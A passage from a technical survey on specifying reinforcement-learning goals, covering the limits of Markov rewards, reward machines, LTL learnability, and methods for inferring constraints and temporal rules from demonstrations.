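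The first family combines several objectives. Suppose each policy of a delivery robot has a safety score and a delivery score, and Alice wants as many deliveries as possible once safety reaches 5. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce this ranking only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. But the weight on safety would have to be zero above the threshold, where extra safety doesn't affect the ranking, and the weight on deliveries would have to be zero below it, where only safety matters. The exceptions are cases where the threshold makes no difference, for example because every policy meets it.

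Risk-averse tasks have a similar problem. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a function to the total that makes each extra unit count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward's return can equal such a function of another reward's return. The only functions of the original return that a new reward can reproduce are those that rescale it or add a constant. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the state may not record that.

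Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as well as what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever returning. A designer who knows the environment can penalise the states that have no way back, but that reward may be wrong in a different environment. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable reward in each known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments, except in trivial cases.

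LTL does not solve this problem, because its formulas describe only what happens along a trace. Computation tree logic, a relative of LTL, can describe what is possible from a state. A designer using LTL could define a proposition "can return" and require that it always hold, but would then have to work out where it is true on each new map.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. They start from preferences between lotteries, in which chance picks one of several histories, and use five axioms:

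1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same share of C does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1.

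The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They are enough to give every history a number, and the reward for a step can then be the change in that number, but this reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if the fifth axiom also holds.

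The cleaning task breaks the fifth axiom. Mopping room B is better than sweeping it if the agent swept room A, but worse if the agent mopped room A. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken or erase a preference, but not to reverse it. Risk aversion can break the same axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If it is averse enough to variation, its best choice is the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1.

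A hard constraint violates continuity. In the lava grid with a ban on red, the detour is better than standing still, which is better than the lava route. Continuity requires some mixture of the detour and the lava route to be as good as standing still. But any mixture with a chance of lava breaks the ban, so it is worse than standing still, and the only mixture without lava is the detour itself, which is better.

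Limits on expected cost can also break independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with their own example. If the agent in the grid may cross the lava on at most one trip in twenty, always taking the detour is better than always crossing, which exceeds the limit. This preference reverses when each option is used for 5% of trips and the detour for the other 95%. The first mixture is still just the detour, worth 7.29. The second crosses the lava on one trip in twenty, which is allowed, and is worth 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 7.29, or about 7.38.

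No penalty can reproduce this soft limit. The best policy always crosses red if the penalty for entering it is below 1.71, and never crosses if the penalty is above 1.71. At exactly 1.71, every mixture of crossing and not crossing scores the same, so the agent has no reason to limit itself to one trip in twenty. A large enough penalty can still have the same effect as a hard ban that the agent is able to obey, though it does not reproduce the whole ranking.

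So the reply from Bowling and colleagues turns the dispute about rewards into one about axioms. Someone who insists that an agent must never do something, whatever the reward, has to give up the continuity axiom, which isn't always sensible. If every move carried a tiny chance of slipping into the lava, requiring that chance to be zero would rule out every policy that moves.

### Reward machines

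The cleaning task is no longer a counterexample if the state of room B also records what the robot did in room A, because a reward of 1 for doing the other job is then Markov. Reward machines add this kind of memory systematically. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes them as finite state machines that specify a reward and show its structure to the agent, which can use that structure to learn faster.

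A reward machine reads the propositions that hold at each step, moves between its own states, and pays a reward that depends on the move. This one covers the drying rule from the grid:

| Machine state | Tile entered | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | blue (water) | wet | 0 |
| wet | brown (mat) | dry | 0 |
| dry | yellow (charger) | finished | 10 |
| wet | yellow (charger) | finished | 0 |

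On any other tile, the machine stays in its current state and gives zero reward. The agent learns from pairs of its tile and the machine's state, and the reward is Markov over those pairs.

This table is a reward function, but it is also close to a specification, because a person can read it, check that a wet robot gets no reward for charging, and change one row. The theorems about Markov rewards therefore depend on what the state records. But someone still has to know that wetness is the part of the history that matters, which is the difficulty Kasenberg and colleagues raised about their care robot.

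*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes LTL as declarative, because a formula states what should happen, and reward machines as procedural, because they specify how to reward the agent. It adds that reward machines have the power of regular expressions and cannot express requirements on infinite sequences, such as returning to the charger repeatedly forever.

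One advantage of reward machines is that they can give different rewards for different successes. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. They prove that reward machines, LTL and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot. A few very general formalisms can express everything that those below them in the comparison can, but they suspect that, in general, no practical method can optimise objectives stated in these formalisms.

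### Ranking the acceptable traces

An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so an agent with an LTL objective maximises the probability that the formula is true. In the grid, ¬red U yellow ("reach yellow, and do not touch red on the way") is true of the four-move detour. It is also true if the robot first spends a hundred moves going back and forth between the start and the water, so the formula gives the robot no reason to hurry. An LTL formula also doesn't rank failures. Once the robot has touched red, G ¬red is false, whether the robot leaves the lava immediately or stays for a hundred more steps.

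A designer can ask for speed by adding a deadline, such as reaching yellow within four moves. But this requires knowing how fast the robot can go. The only route that meets a three-move deadline crosses the lava, while a ten-move deadline still lets the robot waste moves.

Another option is to change what the operators mean. Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each operator a random time limit. If "eventually" had a 10% chance of expiring before each move, a four-move route would succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a six-move route with probability of about 0.53. This makes the faster route better. But the time limits also weaken prohibitions, because "never touch red" becomes "do not touch red before the time limit expires".

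### Learning to satisfy a formula

Requirements without a time limit also make it harder to guarantee what an agent will learn. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best one. The number of steps it needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

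*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. This includes "stay off red for the next 100 steps" but excludes "never touch red" and "eventually reach yellow".

Their counterexample uses two worlds. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions and must eventually reach the goal. In the first world, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second world is the same except that the two actions are swapped. An agent that knew which world it was in could succeed with certainty by repeating the action that can reach the goal.

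The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart until it has left the waiting state at least once during training. Any policy's chances of success in the two worlds add to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. Yang and colleagues show that the number of training steps must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p). If δ is 0.1, that is 161 steps when p is 0.01, about 1,600 when p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, no number of steps fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example, the number of steps needed rose steeply as p fell.

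Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because they give distant outcomes almost no weight. If it takes a million steps to leave the waiting state, both actions have almost the same discounted value, so choosing the wrong one matters little. The better guarantee for rewards therefore applies to an easier problem, which may not be the one that someone who really means "never" wants solved.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) restores a guarantee by giving the algorithm one more piece of information, the ε-recurrence time. Every run eventually settles into some group of states that it never leaves. The recurrence time is the number of steps a run needs to visit every state in such a group twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For a whole decision process, it is the largest value over all policies that depend only on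 the current state.

Their algorithm builds a model of the world from runs of this length. It treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as certain to succeed, so the agent tries it. It stops when the best policy in the model uses only well-tested actions within that time. The number of steps needed is polynomial in the recurrence time and the usual quantities. In a small grid with a recurrence time of 19, the algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every observed run found an optimal policy.

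If the recurrence time is unknown, the smallest nonzero transition probability gives an upper bound on it, but this bound can be extremely loose. In the two-world example with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the recurrence time is about 3,000 steps, but the bound is about 22 billion. A designer may do better to put a time limit in the rule. A robot that will run for a known number of steps only needs to stay off red for that long.

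These results concern learning by trial and error in an unknown world. They don't prevent a designer with an accurate model from building a policy that satisfies a formula.

### A reward for the goal, constraints for the limits

Many authors therefore use a reward to specify the goal and rank the acceptable ways of reaching it, and constraints to rule out behaviour that is unacceptable however high its reward.

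Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list constrained goals as more expressive than Markov rewards and compatible with dynamic programming, the standard way of computing a policy from the values of later states. Skalse and Abate also note that algorithms already exist for maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

With this division, premise 2 only has to hold for the limits. The designer still has to decide which wishes are limits. If an owner would let the robot get wet to save ten minutes but not to save one, that preference is a trade-off and belongs in the reward. Most methods for inferring constraints assume that someone has already made this separation. They take the reward for the goal as known and look for limits that would explain why the demonstrator did not get more of that reward.

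## Inferring forbidden states, actions and features

Premise 3 is that an algorithm can infer the rule from demonstrations. When the rule forbids a state, an action or a feature, most methods rely on the idea that if the demonstrator did not take an available route with a higher reward, something on that route was probably forbidden.

In the lava grid with no penalty on red, a demonstrator who takes the detour gives up 1.71 of reward. The red tile is the only tile on the lava route that the detour avoids, so a demonstrator who wants as much reward as possible must have some reason to stay off red. This reasoning works only if the reward is known, because a demonstrator who enjoys water would take the same detour.

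### Ruling out the cheaper routes

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a search. They assume the designer knows how the system moves and what quantity the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as path length. Their algorithm samples trajectories with a lower value of that quantity than the demonstration. If the demonstration has the lowest value of any safe trajectory, each sampled trajectory must break the unknown constraint somewhere.

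One method divides the space into cells and gives each cell a variable, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The variables along each demonstration must add up to 0, and those along each trajectory that scores better than a demonstration on the task objective must add up to at least 1. A solver looks for values that meet all these conditions. To test a cell, the algorithm marks it as safe and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is certainly unsafe.

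A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of unsafe cells. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the algorithm uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe. If it also uses the shorter trajectories, which must be unsafe, three sets remain. No further demonstration can distinguish these three, because they differ only in two cells, and no shorter path enters one of those cells without the other.

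Chou and colleagues prove more generally that demonstrations can show a particular state to be unsafe only if it lies within one time step's movement of the obstacle's edge. A path into the middle of an obstacle has to cross the edge first, so it shows only that something along the way is unsafe. To classify the remaining states, the designer has to add an assumption, for example that neighbouring cells are usually alike.

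The deduction also becomes weaker when the demonstrator isn't optimal. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The map inferred in this experiment had a larger error than those in their other experiments.

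### Choosing the most likely constraint

When several constraints fit the demonstrations, Chou and colleagues leave it to the designer to say which is preferable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable they make the demonstrations. They use the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. Under a constraint set C, the probability of a trace that obeys C is

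P(trace | C) = exp(R(trace)) / Z(C),

and the probability of any other trace is zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the traces that obey C. Since the reward R is known and fixed, C can affect the likelihood in only two ways. If C excludes even one demonstration, the likelihood drops to zero. Otherwise, the more traces C excludes, the smaller Z(C) becomes and the more probable the demonstrations are. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without excluding a demonstration.

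Suppose there are three routes to a goal, with rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and ten demonstrations all take the middle route.

| Forbidden | Probability of best route | Probability of middle route | Probability of worst route | Probability that all ten take the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| worst route | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 in 500,000 |
| best route | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4% |
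| best and worst | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A ban on the best route explains most of the demonstrators' behaviour, while a ban on the worst route explains very little, because few of them would have taken it anyway. Yet forbidding both gives the highest likelihood. In any world, forbidding a trace that nobody demonstrated raises the likelihood, because it removes that trace's contribution to Z(C). If the algorithm may choose any constraint, it will therefore forbid, in each state, every action that no demonstrator took there. The resulting agent could only repeat moves from the demonstrations.

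The designer therefore has to restrict the candidate set, the constraints among which the algorithm may choose. Scobee and Sastry consider a library of plausible constraints and a penalty on the number of constraints, but settle on a greedy search. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as a colour. The search goes as follows:

1. For each candidate, calculate what fraction of traces would violate it at least once under the current model.
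2. Discard the candidates that any demonstration violates.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the largest fraction to the constraint set, and update the model.
4. Repeat until a new constraint improves the fit by less than a threshold.

After two steps, the greedy search has removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair of candidates would have. This guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of steps grows.

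Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts exactly the observed proportions of traces. In the three-route example, the divergence is 1.41 at first, 0.31 after a ban on the best route and 0 after a ban on both. With the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, the algorithm would accept both bans. It would also accept both after a single demonstration, because the divergence depends on proportions and not on the number of demonstrations.

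The result also depends on how strictly the model assumes people follow the reward. If the rewards were −6, −9 and −12, banning the best route would reduce the divergence from 3.05 to 0.05, and the search would stop before adding the worst route to the list. The demonstrations and the order of the routes are the same in both cases, and someone reading the list would not see the assumption that changed the result.

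### A grid with known rules, and people walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent can move in eight directions. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, has to reach the bottom right, and loses reward for distance travelled. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints on features, actions and states, all of them correct.

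The inferred list missed one of the true rules, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so even an agent without the rule would almost never make it, and its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence of a ban. If someone reused the list for a task with a goal at the upper left, it would not stop the agent from making the forbidden move.

The experiment also shows that a model can predict the demonstrated behaviour very well even when many of its bans are false. This happened with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold. More demonstrations or a higher threshold reduced the share of false bans.

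In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned a reward from earlier walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm marked enough of the obstacle's squares as forbidden to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A lower threshold might have marked the whole obstacle, but could also have marked more squares outside it.

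Someone who knew the room could quickly delete the three stray squares, a correction of the kind readable rules are meant to allow. The forbidden diagonal would be harder to restore, because nothing on the list shows that it is missing.

### Penalties and probabilities

Scobee and Sastry's method outputs a short list that anyone can read, but it requires every demonstration to obey every rule, and it is exact only in worlds without randomness. Later methods relax these conditions, but their output is often somewhat harder to read.

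Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, allow for rules that people sometimes break, such as a speed limit in an emergency. They learn a complete reward from the demonstrations and subtract the known reward, which leaves a separate penalty for each state, action and colour. The 9-by-9 grid has 92 penalties, one for each of the 81 cells, eight moves and three colour values, and a person can look up any of them by name. A large enough reward elsewhere can still outweigh these penalties.

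To compare these penalties with bans, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the item is forbidden, using 1/(1 + exp(−(w − σ)/σ)), where w is the penalty and σ measures how widely the rewards vary. A penalty equal to σ gives 0.5, but a penalty of zero still gives 0.27, so the result is hard to read as a literal probability. With a cut-off of 0.6, the method recovered the hard constraints on Scobee and Sastry's grid about as well as their own method did. It also worked in grids where one move in ten failed at random.

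Glazier and colleagues score only false bans. They argue that counting missed bans would be misleading, because the demonstrations may contain no information about a blocked corner that no sensible path goes near. Their measure is fair for comparing algorithms, but an overseer also needs to know about missed bans, particularly if the agent will later have a different goal.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* handles another kind of soft constraint, which limits the agent's total cost per episode on average.

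### Neural costs and several tasks

A robot with continuous motion has no list of cells to choose from, so most methods for such robots train a neural network to output a cost. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the training as three nested loops:

- The inner loop trains a policy to maximise r − λc, the known reward minus a weight λ times the current cost.
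- The middle loop raises λ while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it otherwise.
- The outer loop changes the cost so that it charges the trained policy as much as possible compared with the demonstrator.

How easily people can read the result depends on the form allowed for the cost function. When Kim and colleagues allowed only a linear function of speed, their algorithm recovered the true speed limit of 0.75 from a simulated four-legged robot's demonstrations. A person can check that number without knowing anything about the training.

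For a maze, Kim and colleagues used a neural network that takes the robot's position as input. The network's weights are not human-readable, but a position has only two coordinates, so they could query the network across the maze and draw the result as a map. This would not work for a cost function with twenty inputs.

With demonstrations of a single task, the network inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks in the maze. Training ten networks separately and combining their maps did not help. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, because the demonstrations together covered much more of the open space. Recovering a cost exactly is far more demanding. Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition is one independent expert policy for every state-action pair, which would mean 81 × 8 = 648 policies on Scobee and Sastry's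 grid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that even an accurate map may show where this particular demonstrator could no longer avoid a crash, rather than the obstacle itself.

### Logic programs and decision trees

A list of forbidden states becomes unreadable as it grows. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, three discs can stand on three pegs in 60 ways, and 33 of these have a larger disc above a smaller one. The rule "never put a disc on a smaller one" covers all 33. In *Inverse reinforcement learning through logic constraint inference* (2023), Baert, Leroux and Simoens combined Scobee and Sastry's method with inductive logic programming, which searches for short general rules that cover a set of examples. They inferred compact rules for the Tower of Hanoi and for simulated traffic.

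That approach needs someone to supply the relations from which the rules are built, such as "larger than". The same three researchers developed a method for numerical features in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023). Their algorithm splits each feature's range around the places where the demonstrations cluster. The resulting decision tree encloses the demonstrations in a set of boxes, and everything outside the boxes is forbidden. This step needs neither the reward nor a simulator.

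The tree translates directly into a formula. In a small example from Baert and colleagues, a robot crosses a square from the point (0.1, 0.1) to the point (0.9, 0.9), going around a forbidden area. The tree has two boxes, and the formula has six clauses, any one of which makes a position forbidden. Most of the clauses only describe the outer edges of the demonstrations. To shorten the formula, Baert and colleagues train an agent on the task, count how often it breaks each clause, and delete the clauses it rarely breaks. Under the one clause that remains, a position is forbidden if x is between 0.1 and 0.7 and y is above 0.3.

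The pruning step returns to the original idea by keeping a rule only if a reward-seeking agent would want to break it. It also deletes true rules that don't matter for this task, much as Scobee and Sastry's search missed the forbidden diagonal.

Baert and colleagues base their safety argument on the claim that the boxes together form a convex set, in which the straight line between any two safe points is also safe. The claim is false, because in their own example the straight line from start to goal passes through (0.5, 0.5), which the pruned formula forbids. The formula can still be used to check one step at a time, as they do in training, but such a check cannot express a rule about order, such as drying off before charging.

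Longer formulas are harder to follow. In one experiment, a simulated robot with 16 distance sensors has to reach a goal while staying out of hazards. A reading of 1 means the robot is in a hazard, so a person could probably state the intended rule in one line. Even after pruning, the learned formula has six separate limits followed by clauses that combine up to four sensors. One clause forbids any position where sensor 0 reads between 0.22 and 0.88, sensor 7 reads between 0.27 and 0.87, and sensor 14 reads above 0.94. It is hard to see what this clause is for, even though each comparison in it is clear.

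The formula that Baert and colleagues learned from recordings of German motorways contains some sensible rules, such as minimum distances to the cars ahead and behind. It also forbids driving slower than 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 kilometres per hour, so a car that obeyed it could not slow down for a traffic jam. Another clause pushes a car out of the right-hand lane when the left lane is clear for a long way in both directions. Baert and colleagues question that rule because it makes the agent prefer the left or middle lane, a problem they could spot only because the rule was readable.

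In simulation, agents that followed the motorway formula left the road less often and had fewer collisions than agents trained on a hand-designed reward. However, the rules did not transfer well between tasks. The robot with the distance sensors earned a reward of 13.9 under rules learned from its own task, but only 0.5 under rules learned from demonstrations of pushing a box among the same kind of hazards. The box-pushing rules were so strict that the robot could barely do its task. Rules learned from the robot's own task were too lenient for pushing the box, and contact with hazards roughly doubled. The hazards were what mattered in both tasks, but the inferred rules also reflected how the demonstrators had moved.

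### When inferring a constraint is the same as inferring a reward

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that for many learned costs, inferring a constraint is no different from inferring a reward. The case for constraints assumes that the two kinds of inference differ.

In the three nested loops, the policy depends only on the product λc. A cost of 1 for entering red with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a weight of 1. So if multiplying any allowed cost by a positive number always gives another allowed cost, the algorithm can learn the product directly and skip the middle loop. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

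Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had limits on where they could go. Their improved version of inverse reinforcement learning earned more reward before its first violation than a standard method with all three loops, and by most measures it broke the constraint in fewer episodes. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two programs used different algorithms to train the policy, so Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler method is always better. The simpler method is at least competitive, so the extra loop added little in these tests.

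The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no rules, because if a cost can only be 0 or 1, multiplying it by three gives a cost that isn't allowed. Scobee and Sastry's lists and Baert and colleagues' formulas are yes-or-no rules, so the methods that produce readable rules are not simply inverse reinforcement learning. But this difference comes from the candidate set, not from the demonstrations. If a demonstrator always takes the detour, a ban on red and a large enough penalty explain the choice equally well, but a method that can output only bans will output the ban.

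The choice between a ban and a penalty matters when the task changes. In Liu and colleagues' two-path example, a ban kept the agent off the shortest path even after the other path became less rewarding, but a penalty did not.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in four small grids. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Agents with the transferred penalties entered forbidden cells, while agents with the transferred constraints learned to avoid them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the upper bound on the number of samples needed is about 100 times higher for inferring a constraint than for inferring a penalty. A transferred constraint guarantees safety only if it is hard. A soft constraint, which allows some violations,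 doesn't guarantee safety but is still more robust to changes in the reward than a penalty.

This argument counts against carrying a penalty over to a new task unchanged, but less clearly against Hugessen and colleagues' way of learning it. They point out that a designer can impose the cost learned by their method as a constraint in the new task and let the algorithm find a new weight. In the two-path example, the weight would then rise until the agent avoided the same state as the demonstrator. The agent would avoid that state because the designer chose to treat the learned cost as a limit, a choice that the demonstrations neither support nor rule out.

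## Inferring temporal rules

The drying rule forbids charging after entering the water without visiting the mat in between. A list of forbidden tiles cannot express this rule, because the demonstrator may visit the water, the mat and the charger, and only the order of visits is restricted. The methods in the previous section would therefore find nothing to forbid in a demonstration of the rule.

Adding a "wet" marker to the state would turn the rule into a ban on a single state. As with the care robot, though, the designer would have to know in advance which part of the past matters. Recording the whole past is impractical, because a robot with four moves has more than a million possible histories after ten steps. A formula refers only to the part of the past that is relevant to the rule. However, searching for a formula is harder, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with their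 length and there is no gradient to guide the choice of which symbol to change.

### Violation cost

An inference method needs to measure how well a formula explains a demonstration. A yes-or-no test can't distinguish small violations from large ones, so Kasenberg and Scheutz use a violation cost. This is the minimum total weight of the time steps that must be deleted from a trace for the rest to satisfy the formula, where a step at position t has weight γᵗ.

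With γ at 0.9, the lava route in the small grid has a violation cost of 0.9 under G ¬red, because the robot is on red at position 1. If it stayed in the lava for positions 1 to 3, the cost would be 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44. The measure also works for rules about order. Take the trace that visits the mat before the water: start, brown, blue, plain, yellow. Deleting the water would satisfy the drying rule at a cost of 0.81, and deleting the arrival at the charger would satisfy it at a cost of 0.66, so the violation cost is 0.66. (These figures cover only the recorded steps. Kasenberg and Scheutz also assume that the agent acts at random once the recording ends, and add the expected cost of that.)

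The formula "true" has a violation cost of zero on every trace, so a low violation cost alone does not show that a formula explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore subtract the expected violation cost of an agent that acts at random in the same world. A formula scores well if the demonstrator follows it and a random agent would not. Their second measure is the formula's length in symbols. Their algorithm keeps a formula unless it has found another that is both shorter and a better explanation. The designer then decides how many extra symbols a better explanation is worth.

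They search for such formulas with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 formulas that all begin with "always". In each of 50 generations, it swaps parts between formulas, makes random changes and keeps the best. They run it 20 times in each of two small worlds.

The first world has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and the other action never does. A demonstrator with the goal G good therefore keeps trying, but in two of the three recordings it never succeeded. When Kasenberg and Scheutz scored formulas by the states the demonstrator reached, G good did no better than "always false", which no trace can satisfy, and 18 of the 20 runs returned "always false". When they instead scored formulas by the demonstrator's actions, using the expected violation cost of those actions, all 20 runs returned G good. When outcomes depend this much on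 chance, the demonstrator's actions are much better evidence of the rule than the states it reaches.

In the second world, a robot vacuums a room and recharges its battery. The demonstrator followed a five-symbol formula that roughly means "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Every run returned G roomClean and G F roomClean ("the room is clean again and again"), but none returned the demonstrator's formula. G F roomClean has only three symbols and explained the recordings slightly better than the true formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the shorter formulas are arguably better descriptions, since they lead to identical behaviour. That is reasonable for this room, but the shorter formulas leave out the vacuuming, which would matter to an overseer who cared how the robot cleaned.

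In a world of 77 states, the search took about five hours on average with the state-based score and nine with the action-based one. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward could express the true rule in both worlds, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster. Their experiments show that the search can work, but not that it has any advantage over rewards.

### A learned reward on a changed map

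Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a reason to prefer the formula. They removed the water and drying mats from the larger lava grid, then used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations of charging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised this reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they deleted one charging tile and kept the reward and discount factor the same, the best route under that reward went through the lava.

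For example, suppose the reward is 10 for charging and −3 for stepping into lava, and a safe charger is two moves away. Going there is worth 0.69 × 10 = 6.9. If that charger disappears, the agent might have to choose between a two-move route that starts with a step into lava, worth 6.9 − 3 = 3.9, and a safe six-move route, worth 0.69⁵ × 10, or about 1.6. It would take the route through lava, because the penalty that was large enough for the first map is too small for this one.

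Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor would fix the problem, but someone would first have to notice the problem and then choose a new value by hand. The example shows that a reward can reproduce the demonstrated behaviour exactly and still fail to enforce the prohibition when one tile changes, though a single constructed example can't show how often this happens with learned rewards.

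### Comparing a rule with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the robot a formula for "reach a charger and avoid lava" and have it infer the drying rule from five demonstrations. They score each candidate formula by its probability given the demonstrations and derive the score from the principle of maximum entropy.

Let p be the demonstrator's success rate, the probability that one of its traces satisfies the formula φ, and let q be the same probability for an agent that acts at random. The maximum-entropy model takes the random agent's traces and reweights them until a fraction p of them satisfy φ. Because a formula is either true or false of a trace, there are only two weights:

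- P(trace | φ) = P_random(trace) × p/q, if the trace satisfies φ
- P(trace | φ) = P_random(trace) × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not

For N demonstrations, these probabilities are multiplied together. The factors P_random(trace) are the same for every formula, so they make no difference to the comparison. If the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ is about p, the remaining factors come to

(p/q)^(Np) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(N(1 − p)) = exp(N × D),

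where D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's success rate and the random agent's. Alone, D would give a formula and its negation the same score. If the demonstrator always avoids red and a random agent avoids it 10% of the time, D is ln 10 for both "never touch red" and "touch red at some point". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore rule out any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent would.

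If all five demonstrations satisfy a formula, p is 1 and the score simplifies to (1/q)⁵. A rule that random behaviour satisfies half the time scores 2⁵ = 32. A rule that random behaviour satisfies 10% of the time scores 10⁵ = 100,000, which is 3,125 times as high. The formula "True", which all behaviour satisfies, scores 1. Because rules that are hard to satisfy by accident score higher, the model can select a rule stricter than the one the demonstrator had in mind.

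A rule can also score well when some demonstrations violate it. If only four of the five demonstrations satisfy the 10% rule, its score is 8⁴ × (0.2/0.9), or about 910, which is still higher than the score of the looser rule that all five satisfy. In Scobee and Sastry's search, a single violation by a demonstrator eliminates a candidate.

### Searching in order of implication

Checking whether the demonstrations satisfy a formula only requires evaluating it on five traces. Computing q is far harder because it requires counting how many of all possible traces satisfy the formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues designed their search to compute q as rarely as possible.

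The search uses implications between formulas to avoid calculating q for every candidate. "Never touch red or blue" implies "never touch red", so a random agent can't satisfy the first more often than the second. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula must score at least as well, so the search doesn't need q for the looser one. The algorithm arranges the candidates in a network that runs from "false", which implies every formula, up to "true", which every formula implies. It starts at "false" and works upwards, calculating q only when more demonstrations satisfy a formula than satisfy any formula directly below it.

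A small grammar generates the candidate formulas. In each one, a condition must hold always or at least once. The condition can be a colour or its absence, two of these joined by "and" or "since", or an implication between two such expressions. After removing formulas that could never be true, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had 930 candidates, including "the robot should be wet before it enters lava".

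The search took about 95 seconds and calculated q for 172 candidates, 18% of the total. It selected exactly the intended drying rule. Joining this rule to the existing formula with "and" gave the robot its complete task. Because the combined formula contains a ban on red, removing a charging tile can't make lava acceptable.

This is a good result for five demonstrations, but the conditions were favourable. The true rule was one of the 930 candidates, the four colours were exactly the propositions the rule needed, and the program could calculate q from an exact model of the grid. The experiment also involved only one rule, in one grid.

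### Rule templates

Many everyday tasks consist of things to avoid, things to finish and an order to finish them in. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the candidates to these three kinds of clause:

- Something must always hold, such as keeping clear of an obstacle.
- A subtask must eventually be done, if the conditions for it are met.
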